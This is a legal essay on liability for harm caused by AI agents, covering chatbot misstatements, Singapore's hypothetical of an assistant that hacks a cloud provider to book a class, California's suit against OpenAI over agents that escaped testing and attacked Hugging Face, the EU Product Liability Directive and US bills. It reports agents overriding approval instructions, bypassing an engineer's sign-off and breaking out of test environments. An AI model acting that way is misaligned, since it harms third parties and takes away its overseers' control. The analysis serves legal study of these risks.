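A small shop can object that it doesn't control the model. The Munich court attributed the overviews to Google partly because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. That reasoning doesn't fit a shop that rents its agent, and liability caps usually keep such a shop from recovering much from its supplier. Two proposals in Congress would put more responsibility on developers. One, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would make them liable if they don't reasonably limit their models' hacking skills. The other, a draft from Representative Trahan, would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

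But the shop still decides whether the agent talks to customers and which questions it answers. It could use ordinary code to display the official refund policy whenever someone asks about refunds, instead of letting the model paraphrase it. The customer can do none of this and usually doesn't know which model the shop uses. It therefore makes sense for the customer to claim from the shop, and for the shop and its suppliers to divide the loss afterwards. If the shop can't recover a fair share from its suppliers, that is a good reason to change the rules between businesses, but the customer should still be paid.

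Disclaimers are a more serious obstacle to the customer's claim, because negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance. A link to the correct page did not protect Air Canada from liability, but the chatbot had not warned Moffatt that its own answer might be wrong. The Munich court also noted that the overview carried no warning. Either decision might have been harder to reach if the AI had displayed a prominent warning.

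A proposed FTC policy offers some support for disclaimers. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the policy would let companies shape what consumers expect of an AI system by clearly and repeatedly disclosing the system's aims. The proposal concerns systems designed to put other objectives ahead of users' requests, so it does not settle what effect a warning about ordinary mistakes would have.

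How much a warning protects a firm should depend largely on whether customers can act on it. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so customers can't use it to identify the wrong ones. If it were enough to defeat a claim, every firm would display it and no customer could safely rely on an agent for anything. "This assistant cannot approve refunds, and only a confirmation email is binding" is much fairer, because the customer knows how to get a reliable answer. A firm that uses such a notice loses some of the agent's convenience, which should discourage firms from using one for every question.

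A warning to users protects a firm less when the victim is someone else. The publishers in Munich, who never relied on the overview themselves, complained that other people might believe it. A small notice beneath the text would not stop everyone from doing so.

### Why the saved copy matters

Moffatt's most important piece of evidence was the screenshot. With an ordinary web page, a customer can often go back and find the same words, or look for an archived copy. An AI agent may give the next person a different answer to the same question, and the firm may have changed the agent in the meantime. (Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.)

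Suppose an agent gives the wrong answer in 2% of conversations. A customer who didn't save the original conversation could ask the question 50 more times and still have a 36% chance of never seeing the error again. If the error did reappear, that would only prove that the agent sometimes makes it. The firm could reply that 98% of customers received the correct answer, so this customer probably did too. That reply isn't quite fair, because people who complain are more likely than others to have received the wrong answer, but the customer would have trouble rebutting it without a copy of the conversation.

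The Munich case shows how quickly the evidence can disappear. The overviews of 20 and 26 January contained similar accusations in different words, and the second added another. Later overviews contained a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google would not accept that the original texts had ever appeared. The court relied on copies attached to emails and on a printout of a full search results page from February.

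Google also argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the original texts no longer appeared. The court disagreed, since Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again and had not signed a binding promise to prevent it. When outputs vary between runs, it is difficult to prove that a statement once appeared, and also difficult for a firm to show that it will not reappear.

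A screenshot is easy to fake and may leave out a warning or an earlier part of the conversation. Air Canada didn't face this problem because its employee had admitted the misleading words. A firm that suspects a forgery needs its own log of the conversation, protected against later changes. If it has a log but doesn't produce it, a court may assume that the contents would hurt its case. Rivers drew this kind of inference in accepting Moffatt's figure of $380 for the bereavement fare, because Air Canada was best placed to give the real price and had not done so.

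Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as a de facto federal standard that will require firms to keep unalterable logs of who authorised a task and within what limits. One remark is weak evidence for such a standard, but the logs would certainly be useful to a firm under FTC investigation. For conversations with customers, a cheaper safeguard is for the shop to email the customer the full transcript as soon as the conversation ends, so that both sides have the same dated copy before any dispute arises.

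## Singapore's test case and losses that nobody could foresee

Air Canada could have found its chatbot's mistake by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares. Some agent errors are much harder to find in advance, because nobody at the firms involved imagined what the agent would do. IMDA convened a working group of Singapore lawyers and academics, which built a hypothetical case around such an error and considered who should pay for it. The group included members from OpenAI, Google and Meta but nobody from a consumer organisation, and IMDA reports the group's disagreements without saying who took which side.

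### Alice's midnight booking

Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may sometimes act unexpectedly, and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice, a customer, keeps her phone number, card details and other personal data in a document on cloud company Z's servers, and gives the agent a link to it. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

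Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, which have industry-standard security, to get the data. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the break-in as a high-impact action that would normally need Alice's approval, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

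Z and the identity theft victims want compensation, but they have no contract with Y or the model developer. Z presumably has a contract with Alice, which might make her responsible for everything her software does on Z's systems, as Railway's enterprise terms do for its customers. Even if it does, few private individuals could pay for the losses from a data breach.

### The negligence claim

Z would first have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship (called proximity), and whether any policy reason weighs against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and the people whose data leaked. Proximity was a problem because Y had no dealings with Z, and if Y owed Z a duty, it might owe one to the whole world. One possible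 answer is that firms sell these agents for mass use and customers expect the firms to fix security flaws. Some members also argued that the more control a firm has over an agent, the more it should have the agent's potential victims in mind.

American law starts from a broader duty. According to an essay on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. But duties to prevent other kinds of loss are more limited, and Z and the identity theft victims lost mostly money.

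If a court did find a duty, it would next ask what each party should have done.

| Party | Precautions it could have taken | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known gaps, such as how often it fails to ask for confirmation | It could not see how Y and Alice would use the model |
| Tooling provider | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly and made the clicks that the model chose |
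| Company Y | Test the agent for unsafe behaviour; build in approvals; disclose the remaining risks | It warned Alice that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first; watch what it does | She did tell it, and nobody can watch an assistant all night |

The group disagreed about how much to expect of the developer. Some members would expect it to guard only against general risks such as data leaks, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model, so it should build stronger safeguards and tell other firms more about the model's weaknesses. The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", which she probably met.

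The group thought Y's disclaimer might affect whether Y owed a duty, but it is hard to see why a warning to Alice should count against Z, which never saw it.

Z must also prove that someone's carelessness caused the break-in. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, the agent had Alice's instruction in its input and overrode it, so better wording from Alice would probably have made no difference. That suggests the fault lies with the developer and Y, who could have tested how reliably the agent follows such instructions. But the agent's written reasoning is weak evidence on its own, and Z would do better to support it with repeated runs.

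Some members thought that the common law could manage these problems of proof, as it has managed others. Other members thought that agents made proof uniquely difficult. For instance, nobody can say exactly how many examples are enough to train a model properly, so a claimant can hardly prove that the developer used too few.

A court may not need such detailed evidence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who argues that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself. This inference is weaker for Alice's agent. A well-made car should almost never run a red light, so if one does, somebody was probably careless. But agents sometimes break rules even when every firm involved has been careful, so a court would need to know roughly how often that happens before treating the break-in as proof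 of carelessness.

### Risk, type and manner of harm

Y's lawyers would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen a personal assistant hacking a cloud company to book a class. How much that argument helps Y depends on what the law required Y to foresee.

| What the defendant should have foreseen | Where it matters | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of harm | Whether a duty of care exists | Foreseeable, in the group's general view |
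| The type of harm | Whether the loss is too remote to recover | Disputed |
| The manner in which the harm happened | Generally irrelevant | An overnight break-in to book a class |

The leading case on the manner of harm is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which IMDA cites. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

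IMDA applies the same idea to a trading agent. The firm that deploys it may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it should foresee that the agent could cause financial losses, if only through bad trades. On this view, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm.

It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the type of harm. If a court calls the harm in Alice's case "financial loss" or "a leak of personal data", Y should have foreseen it, because its agent handles payments and personal data. If the court calls it "damage from a cyberattack on a hosting company", Y has a better chance of escaping liability. The group thought it could be argued that the break-in was an abnormal escalation from everyday errands. The trading example also relies on a very broad description, because it has to cover both a firm losing its own money on bad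 trades and the theft of someone else's money.

Some members went further and argued that unpredictability is foreseeable. Everyone in the industry knows that agents do unexpected things, so a firm that builds or deploys one arguably accepts the risk. A firm also chooses how much autonomy to allow, for example by giving the agent a web browser. The group heard about a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. Alice's agent did much the same before it turned to hacking.

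The losses that firms should foresee also change over time. IMDA published its paper in May 2026. By August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) had reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and breached other organisations. A developer would now find it much harder to call a break-in by its agent unimaginable.

However, "something unexpected will happen" doesn't identify a type of harm. If it were enough, the remoteness rule would never exclude a loss caused by an agent. Even if the argument were accepted, not every firm would be liable, because negligence also requires carelessness, and a firm can take every reasonable precaution against a harm it foresees and still be unable to prevent it.

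### What reasonable care might require

Y could test for this kind of behaviour by putting obstacles in the agent's way. It could take a document offline or make the approver unavailable, then count how often the agent waits, gives up or tries to get round the obstacle. Ordinary tests in which every website works would probably never reveal the problem. Even 1,000 runs with obstacles and no failures would not rule out a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so Y would need other safeguards too.

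The best safeguard is probably an approval step in ordinary code that stops the agent if nobody answers. Alice had told the agent to ask first, but that instruction depended on the model following it. With the approval step in place, Alice would have missed her class and Z would have lost nothing. The code would have to recognise which actions need approval, which is easy for a payment but harder for a series of clicks on a website.

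Permissions and monitoring can cover some of the remaining risk. Y could restrict the agent to the booking site and the normal page for Alice's document, and use software that cuts it off if it starts probing a server. The group doubted that people can meaningfully supervise fast, complex agents at every step. It discussed a graduated approach in which firms monitor routine actions and require human approval for significant ones.

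In January 2026 Singapore published guidance on AI agents that advises firms to choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's access to tools and data, and require approval for certain actions. Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026) notes that firms have no legal obligation to follow it. A court could still judge a firm's conduct against it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English judges to consider industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the firm tested it.

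Cost matters as well. American courts sometimes use a test known as the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is its size. If the precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side should be the reduction in expected loss.

Suppose strangers, rather than the shop, lose money when the refund agent makes errors. The expected loss is $54,000 a year, and the $5,000 daily limit would cut it to $4,500. If the limit costs $1,000 a year to maintain, a shop that leaves it out is plainly careless. Having an employee approve all 10,000 refunds would cost about $10,000 a year, at two minutes each and $30 an hour. This would be worthwhile if it were the only safeguard, but once the shop has the limit, approvals could save at most $4,500. On this test,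 a shop with the limit and no approvals has taken reasonable care, but strangers still lose an average of $4,500 a year.

Real courts rarely have such precise figures, and nobody knows the probability that Alice's agent will hack a cloud company. But the example shows that predictable losses can remain even when people take reasonable care. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in Alice's case had taken reasonable care.

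### Alice's case under strict liability

Under strict liability, Z would not have to argue about whether the firms took enough care. In the version the group considered first, the model developer, system provider and deployer would all be liable from the start, and a victim could claim from any of them. The firms would then divide the loss among themselves in separate proceedings, partly according to how much control each had. Because those proceedings could take years, the law might name one firm to pay first.

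Suppose Z lost $200,000 and 100 identity theft victims lost $3,000 each, for a total of $500,000. If Y paid everyone and a court later held the model developer 60% responsible, Y could expect $300,000 back. But if Y's contract capped the developer's liability at 12 months' fees, Y might recover only a small part of that. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a cap can limit one firm's claim against another once both are liable to a victim.

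Supporters in the group argued that victims would be paid sooner and that firms would have a reason to sell agents for narrower purposes with better safeguards. Critics worried about the scale of the liability, because one agent can leak the data of thousands of strangers, whereas an exploding kettle can injure only the people near it. They also feared that users would take less care and that firms that invest in testing would be treated no better than those that do not. Other members replied that a careful firm still chose to sell a product it knew to be unpredictable.

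The second objection is overstated. A firm with better safeguards causes fewer losses and so pays less, even if its care doesn't count in its favour after an accident. The worry about scale is harder to answer, and the group discussed several ways to limit liability. Under a $250,000 cap, each victim in the example would recover half of their loss. A rule that covers only direct victims would presumably compensate Z but leave the people whose data leaked with nothing, although they could do least to protect themselves. Lawmakers could also restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers.

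Alternatively, the law could presume that a firm was careless unless it proves otherwise. Y has the test results and Z does not, so this would put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence. But Z would still bear the loss if Y proved it had taken care.

### How English law might treat the same case

According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on non-deliberate harm from AI in English private law, existing rules can deal with most cases. But some of those rules would give Z less help against software than against a person.

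Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the taskforce thinks this can't apply to an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. If a company's human assistant had broken into Z's servers while doing the job, Z might have been able to recover from the company without proving that it was careless, but if the company's software does so, Z has to prove that a person or firm was careless. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently.

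Non-delegable duties partly fill this gap. A hospital owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot pass to a contractor, so it can be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps itself. It can then seek a contribution from the developer. These duties are rare, and an online shop is unlikely to owe one. They may not cover a true residual loss either. Under the general rule described in *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), the organisation is liable for its contractor's negligence, so a patient's claim could still fail if the developer had been careful too.

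A third doctrine, material contribution to damage, helps when several careless parties contribute to one harm and the but-for test would let them all escape liability. The taskforce's example is two waste plants, one run by AI, that carelessly release equal amounts of waste and together push a river's pollution over a threshold. The problem is clearer with three plants. If each releases 40 units and the river becomes toxic above 70, no plant could have caused the harm alone, but removing any one would still leave 80 units. Each plant could therefore claim that its waste made no difference. Under the doctrine, a court could hold all three liable.

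The same could happen with an agent if the developer, Y and the tooling provider each carelessly left out a safeguard, and any two of the three safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the doctrine could not apply to AI. The doctrine still requires carelessness, so it would help Z identify who must pay only if somebody was at fault.

The taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But the taskforce's exception depends on whether the kind of act was foreseeable, while the usual remoteness rule depends on whether the type of harm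 was. If a court took the exception's wording literally, Y could escape liability by showing that hacking was unforeseeable, even though a data leak was foreseeable. *Hughes* suggests that a court should be reluctant to accept this argument.

Other parts of the statement favour developers. Burges Salmon reports that the maker of a narrow application is likely to be liable for harm, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman adds that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless they develop the law further. As systems become more autonomous, it is easier to foresee that something will go wrong but harder to predict a particular act or trace it to a careless decision. Companies like Y are in the weakest position, because they may be liable to victims but unable to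 recover their losses from the developer.

The taskforce also suggests that an application developer who has issued updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. This seems to punish responsible developers and give them a reason to stop issuing updates. A&O Shearman thinks this incentive will do little damage, since a firm that stops fixing known problems makes accidents more likely and may breach any duty it already owes.

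### California's suit against OpenAI

An American court may soon have to decide whether an agent's attack on a third party was foreseeable. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

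The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These two claims are consistent. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed safeguards that its released products have, and tested the models in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. On that account, OpenAI could have foreseen the attack without predicting what any particular agent would do.

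Past incidents may be the state's best evidence. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also lists earlier cases involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others. OpenAI could argue that it could not have foreseen a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents from a few smaller incidents. But if the earlier agents had also entered outsiders' systems without permission, the attack differed mainly in the scale and manner of the harm.

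Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This claim may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It also makes the attack harder to describe as unforeseeable, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the risk.

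The case is easier for the claimant than Alice's in two ways. OpenAI developed the models, built the agents and ran them, so the court won't have to divide responsibility among several firms. California also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. It is suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which covers serious interference with rights that the public shares, and, under a state unfair competition law, for allegedly misleading the public about its testing. A ruling for California would therefore not settle whether a company in Z's position can sue for negligence.

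The state wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. The civil penalties depend on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000 if each incident counted once, but the total could be far higher if the court counted every user whom OpenAI misled. Hugging Face is not a party to the case and would have to bring its own claim for damages.

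If the allegations are true, OpenAI left out precautions it knew how to take, so this was not a residual loss. The harder case would involve a developer that kept its safeguards on, watched its agents closely and still failed to stop them.

### Who should bear a loss that is nobody's fault

Slaughter and May notes that under English law, unless a contract says otherwise, the victim typically bears the loss when nobody is at fault. This avoids the cost of moving money from one blameless party to another, and it protects makers of new products from claims over harm they could not have prevented. Some victims can also protect themselves, as Z can by improving its security, keeping backups and buying insurance.

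Several scholars think the law of fault can deal with most of the problem. Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern general-purpose models, and another Lawfare essay argues that existing negligence and product liability rules need only targeted adjustments. Yet the people whose data leaked from Z gained nothing from Alice's agent and had no say in how anyone used it. IMDA suggests considering whether the firms that benefit from an agent also bear its risks. On that ground, leaving the loss with these victims is very hard to defend.

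Making the deployer pay would spread the loss among those who benefit, since a shop could add the cost to its prices. It would also give the shop a reason to consider not using an agent. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop $3,000 a year compared with a simpler program that makes no such errors, but its errors still cost strangers $4,500 a year. The agent does more harm than good, but the shop will switch to the simpler program only if it has to pay for the errors.

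The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a broad version of this rule. Whoever deploys an AI would be liable as though they had taken its actions themselves, so the law would treat OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face. Where liability depends on intent, courts would ask what the AI intended. That would be difficult because the main evidence would often be the agent's own written reasoning.

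A rule for deployers must also define who counts as one. The group discussed treating Alice as a deployer because she set the agent's goals and limits, but generally preferred to call her a user. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that liability for agents should depend on control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent departed from its task. Alice had little control, authorised only a booking and told the agent to ask before doing anything serious. Making her pay for a cyberattack would be unfair, and Z would probably never collect the money.

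The case for holding the developer liable is strongest when the harm comes from a general tendency of the model. A tendency to break into computers when something blocks a task could affect thousands of products, and the developer can reduce it in all of them at once. Lior thinks leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose choices contribute to the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful models, but only for catastrophic harm, which would probably exclude Alice's case. A developer liable for every error would also have to pay for harm from uses it couldn't see, such as a shop giving its agent unlimited access to a bank account.

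The fairest way to divide losses probably depends on the error. A shop should bear the cost of wrong refunds, because it chose the agent's task and can limit the payments. When a consumer's assistant hacks a stranger, the company that sold the assistant should pay the victim first and then recover a share from the developer, regardless of any liability cap in their contract. A careful company would sometimes have to pay, but it could absorb the loss better than someone whose only connection with the agent was storing a document on the same servers.

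Courts applying negligence law cannot simply adopt that division. A human who broke into Z's servers would normally have to compensate Z and could face prosecution. But the agent has no assets and cannot be sued. Alice told it to ask first, and Y and the developer may both prove that they took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil warns that this gap may leave nobody liable. IMDA also accepts that there may be no liable party when an agent causes a truly unforeseeable type of harm. Z and the identity theft victims would then bear the full $500,000.

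## The EU Product Liability Directive and liability without fault

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union should be able to claim compensation for damage from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Only individuals can claim under the new rules, and only for certain kinds of damage.

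The directive's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Products on the market by then stay under the old law.

A directive works through national legislation, and many countries are behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to finish in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as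 possible.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Software is a product under the directive, whether the customer runs it on their own computer or rents it over the internet. Information is not a product, so it is debatable whether the directive covers a chatbot's wrong answer. The directive applies more clearly to an agent that deletes a file.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or markets it as their own, which includes the system provider. The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if the model made the agent defective. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or EU representative. If a provider builds its agent on a free model that volunteers released non-commercially, the provider is liable for defects in the model and the volunteers are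 not.

Deployers are not on the list, but a shop can become a manufacturer by building its own agent or substantially modifying someone else's. It may also become one if it puts its own name on a rented agent and so appears to be the manufacturer.

No contract or national law can cap what the victim recovers, but a cap may still limit what the provider later recovers from the model developer.

### Defects and updates

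A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the safety expectations of the public at large, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes dull emails. Courts must take into account foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, and any ability to learn after the sale. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Company Y, which sold the assistant in Singapore's test case, could not rely on its warning that the agent might act unexpectedly. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

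Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't if the defect came from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This control extends to updates from other companies that the manufacturer authorises. A system provider that lets the model developer replace the model automatically has probably authorised the replacement, and would then be liable if the new model makes the agent unsafe.

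A big enough update makes the agent a new product, so an agent first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and it must create, change or increase a hazard. It is unclear how many model replacements would meet that test.

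### An agent that is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose a family uses an agent to tidy the files on its home computer. The agent does the job correctly except in one run in 1,000, when it permanently deletes the family's photos. A specialist charges €400 to recover them.

A court would have to judge the agent rather than a single run, because a run is not a product. A bad run is still evidence about the agent, but its weight depends on what the court compares it with.

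One could compare the run that deleted the family's photos to a manufacturing flaw, such as a crack in one glass bottle out of 1,000. The other 999 bottles show what the manufacturer intended, and the manufacturer can't defend itself by pointing out that most of its bottles are sound. On this view, the family needs only a reliable record of the faulty run, and the 999 correct runs help its case by showing how the agent should have behaved.

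The error can instead be compared to a design flaw, which every copy of a product shares. The court would then have to decide whether an agent with this error rate is safe enough, and the 999 correct runs would help the provider. The family would need evidence of how often the error occurs and how much damage it does, and ideally evidence of a safer design.

The directive has a single test of defect and does not require a court to choose between these comparisons. The design comparison fits the facts better, because the same model and instructions produced all 1,000 runs and nothing went wrong in production. But it doesn't necessarily favour the provider. A family that uses the agent 50 times a year has about a 5% chance of losing its photos each year and a 39% chance over ten years. Few people would expect that from a program that tidies files, especially when the provider could have kept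 deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days. If the agent instead put a photo in the wrong folder once in 1,000 jobs, hardly anyone would call it unsafe.

One successful claim could help many other families, because the recitals allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. That series might be one day's output of bottles or every copy of a software version, although the software provider might argue that different settings or instructions make the copies different. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that court decisions will take some time to clarify how the new rules work in practice.

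### Disclosure and presumptions

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 of the directive make this easier. Once the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as an empty folder and the agent's activity history, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

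The provider may have to compile new documents from its existing records, such as a list of all reported deletions by model version. It probably doesn't have to run the agent another 1,000 times, because the recital refers only to available evidence. Hiring an expert to do those runs could easily cost the family more than the €400 at stake.

| What the family shows | What the court must presume |
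|---|---|
| The provider failed to disclose evidence as required | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

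The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes the family's photos when asked to tidy them looks like a similar case, unless the family had typed something like "clear out everything old". If the law required a logging function, its absence counts as a breach of a safety rule.

The last presumption matters most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and the family would not have to explain how the agent works or why that makes proof hard. The recitals also contrast "likely" with the high degree of probability that many national laws require. In a country with such a law, the expert's finding of a 67% chance that an instruction caused an overpayment might not meet the ordinary standard, but the same figure for the family's photos could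 be enough for the presumption. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption easier to use. That wording could conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules.

### The defences

The most contested defence in Article 11 concerns development risk. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew.

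This defence is unlikely to succeed for the file-tidying agent. A provider that ran 3,000 realistic tests would very probably have seen a deletion. Rarer errors take far more tests to find, but the article makes no exception for expensive testing. The defence is more likely to succeed for behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Even then, a claimant could reply that experts already knew agents sometimes break rules to finish a task.

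Countries can also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. The same agent could therefore lead to liability in Finland but not in Germany.

A model developer has a separate defence if the defect came from the agent's design or from the system provider's instructions to the developer. Providers and developers will probably often dispute this, since an agent's behaviour depends on both its model and the product around it. A hacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but carelessness by the victim can.

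### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for work, and financial loss that does not result from covered damage. Most of the losses in the earlier cases would therefore fall outside it, even if EU law applied.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
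|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | PocketOS is a company, and it used the data for business |
| The shop's $500,000 refund error | No | The shop lost only money |
| A mistaken charge to a stranger's card | No | The stranger lost only money |
| Jake Moffatt's overpaid air fare | No | Moffatt lost only money |
| Identity theft after Alice's agent exposed people's documents | Probably not | The agent leaked the data but did not destroy it |
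| The family's deleted photos | Yes | The family used them privately |
| A flooded home after an agent turns off the heating and the pipes freeze | Yes | The water damaged private property |

The rules for data are stricter than for other property. A freelance designer who uses one laptop for both work and family life can claim for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of any file used for work. The family with the photos would have no financial loss to claim if it could restore them from a backup for free. Whether it could claim for distress depends on national law.

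### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of these gaps. It would have helped victims who sue for fault under national law, including companies and people with purely financial losses where national law compensates them. The proposal would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did or failed to do.

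In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. A business harmed by an agent must now rely on its contracts and on national laws, which differ in how much evidence they require the other side to disclose. However, the proposal would not have made anyone pay for a residual loss, because the victim would still have needed to establish fault.

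### Four American proposals

American courts have begun to apply product liability to AI without a new statute. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for example, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

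Several members of Congress think existing law is not enough. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarises section by section in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a bill on hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The same month, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill for legislators to adopt.

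| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Conditions and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Harm to a business or consumer | The claimant must prove careless design, a missing warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking | Operators must have known of the risk; developers must have lacked reasonable safeguards and known, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
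| Trahan's draft | Developers | Harm that their agents cause | Reasonable care is no defence |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | Neither reasonable care nor the AI's autonomy is a defence |

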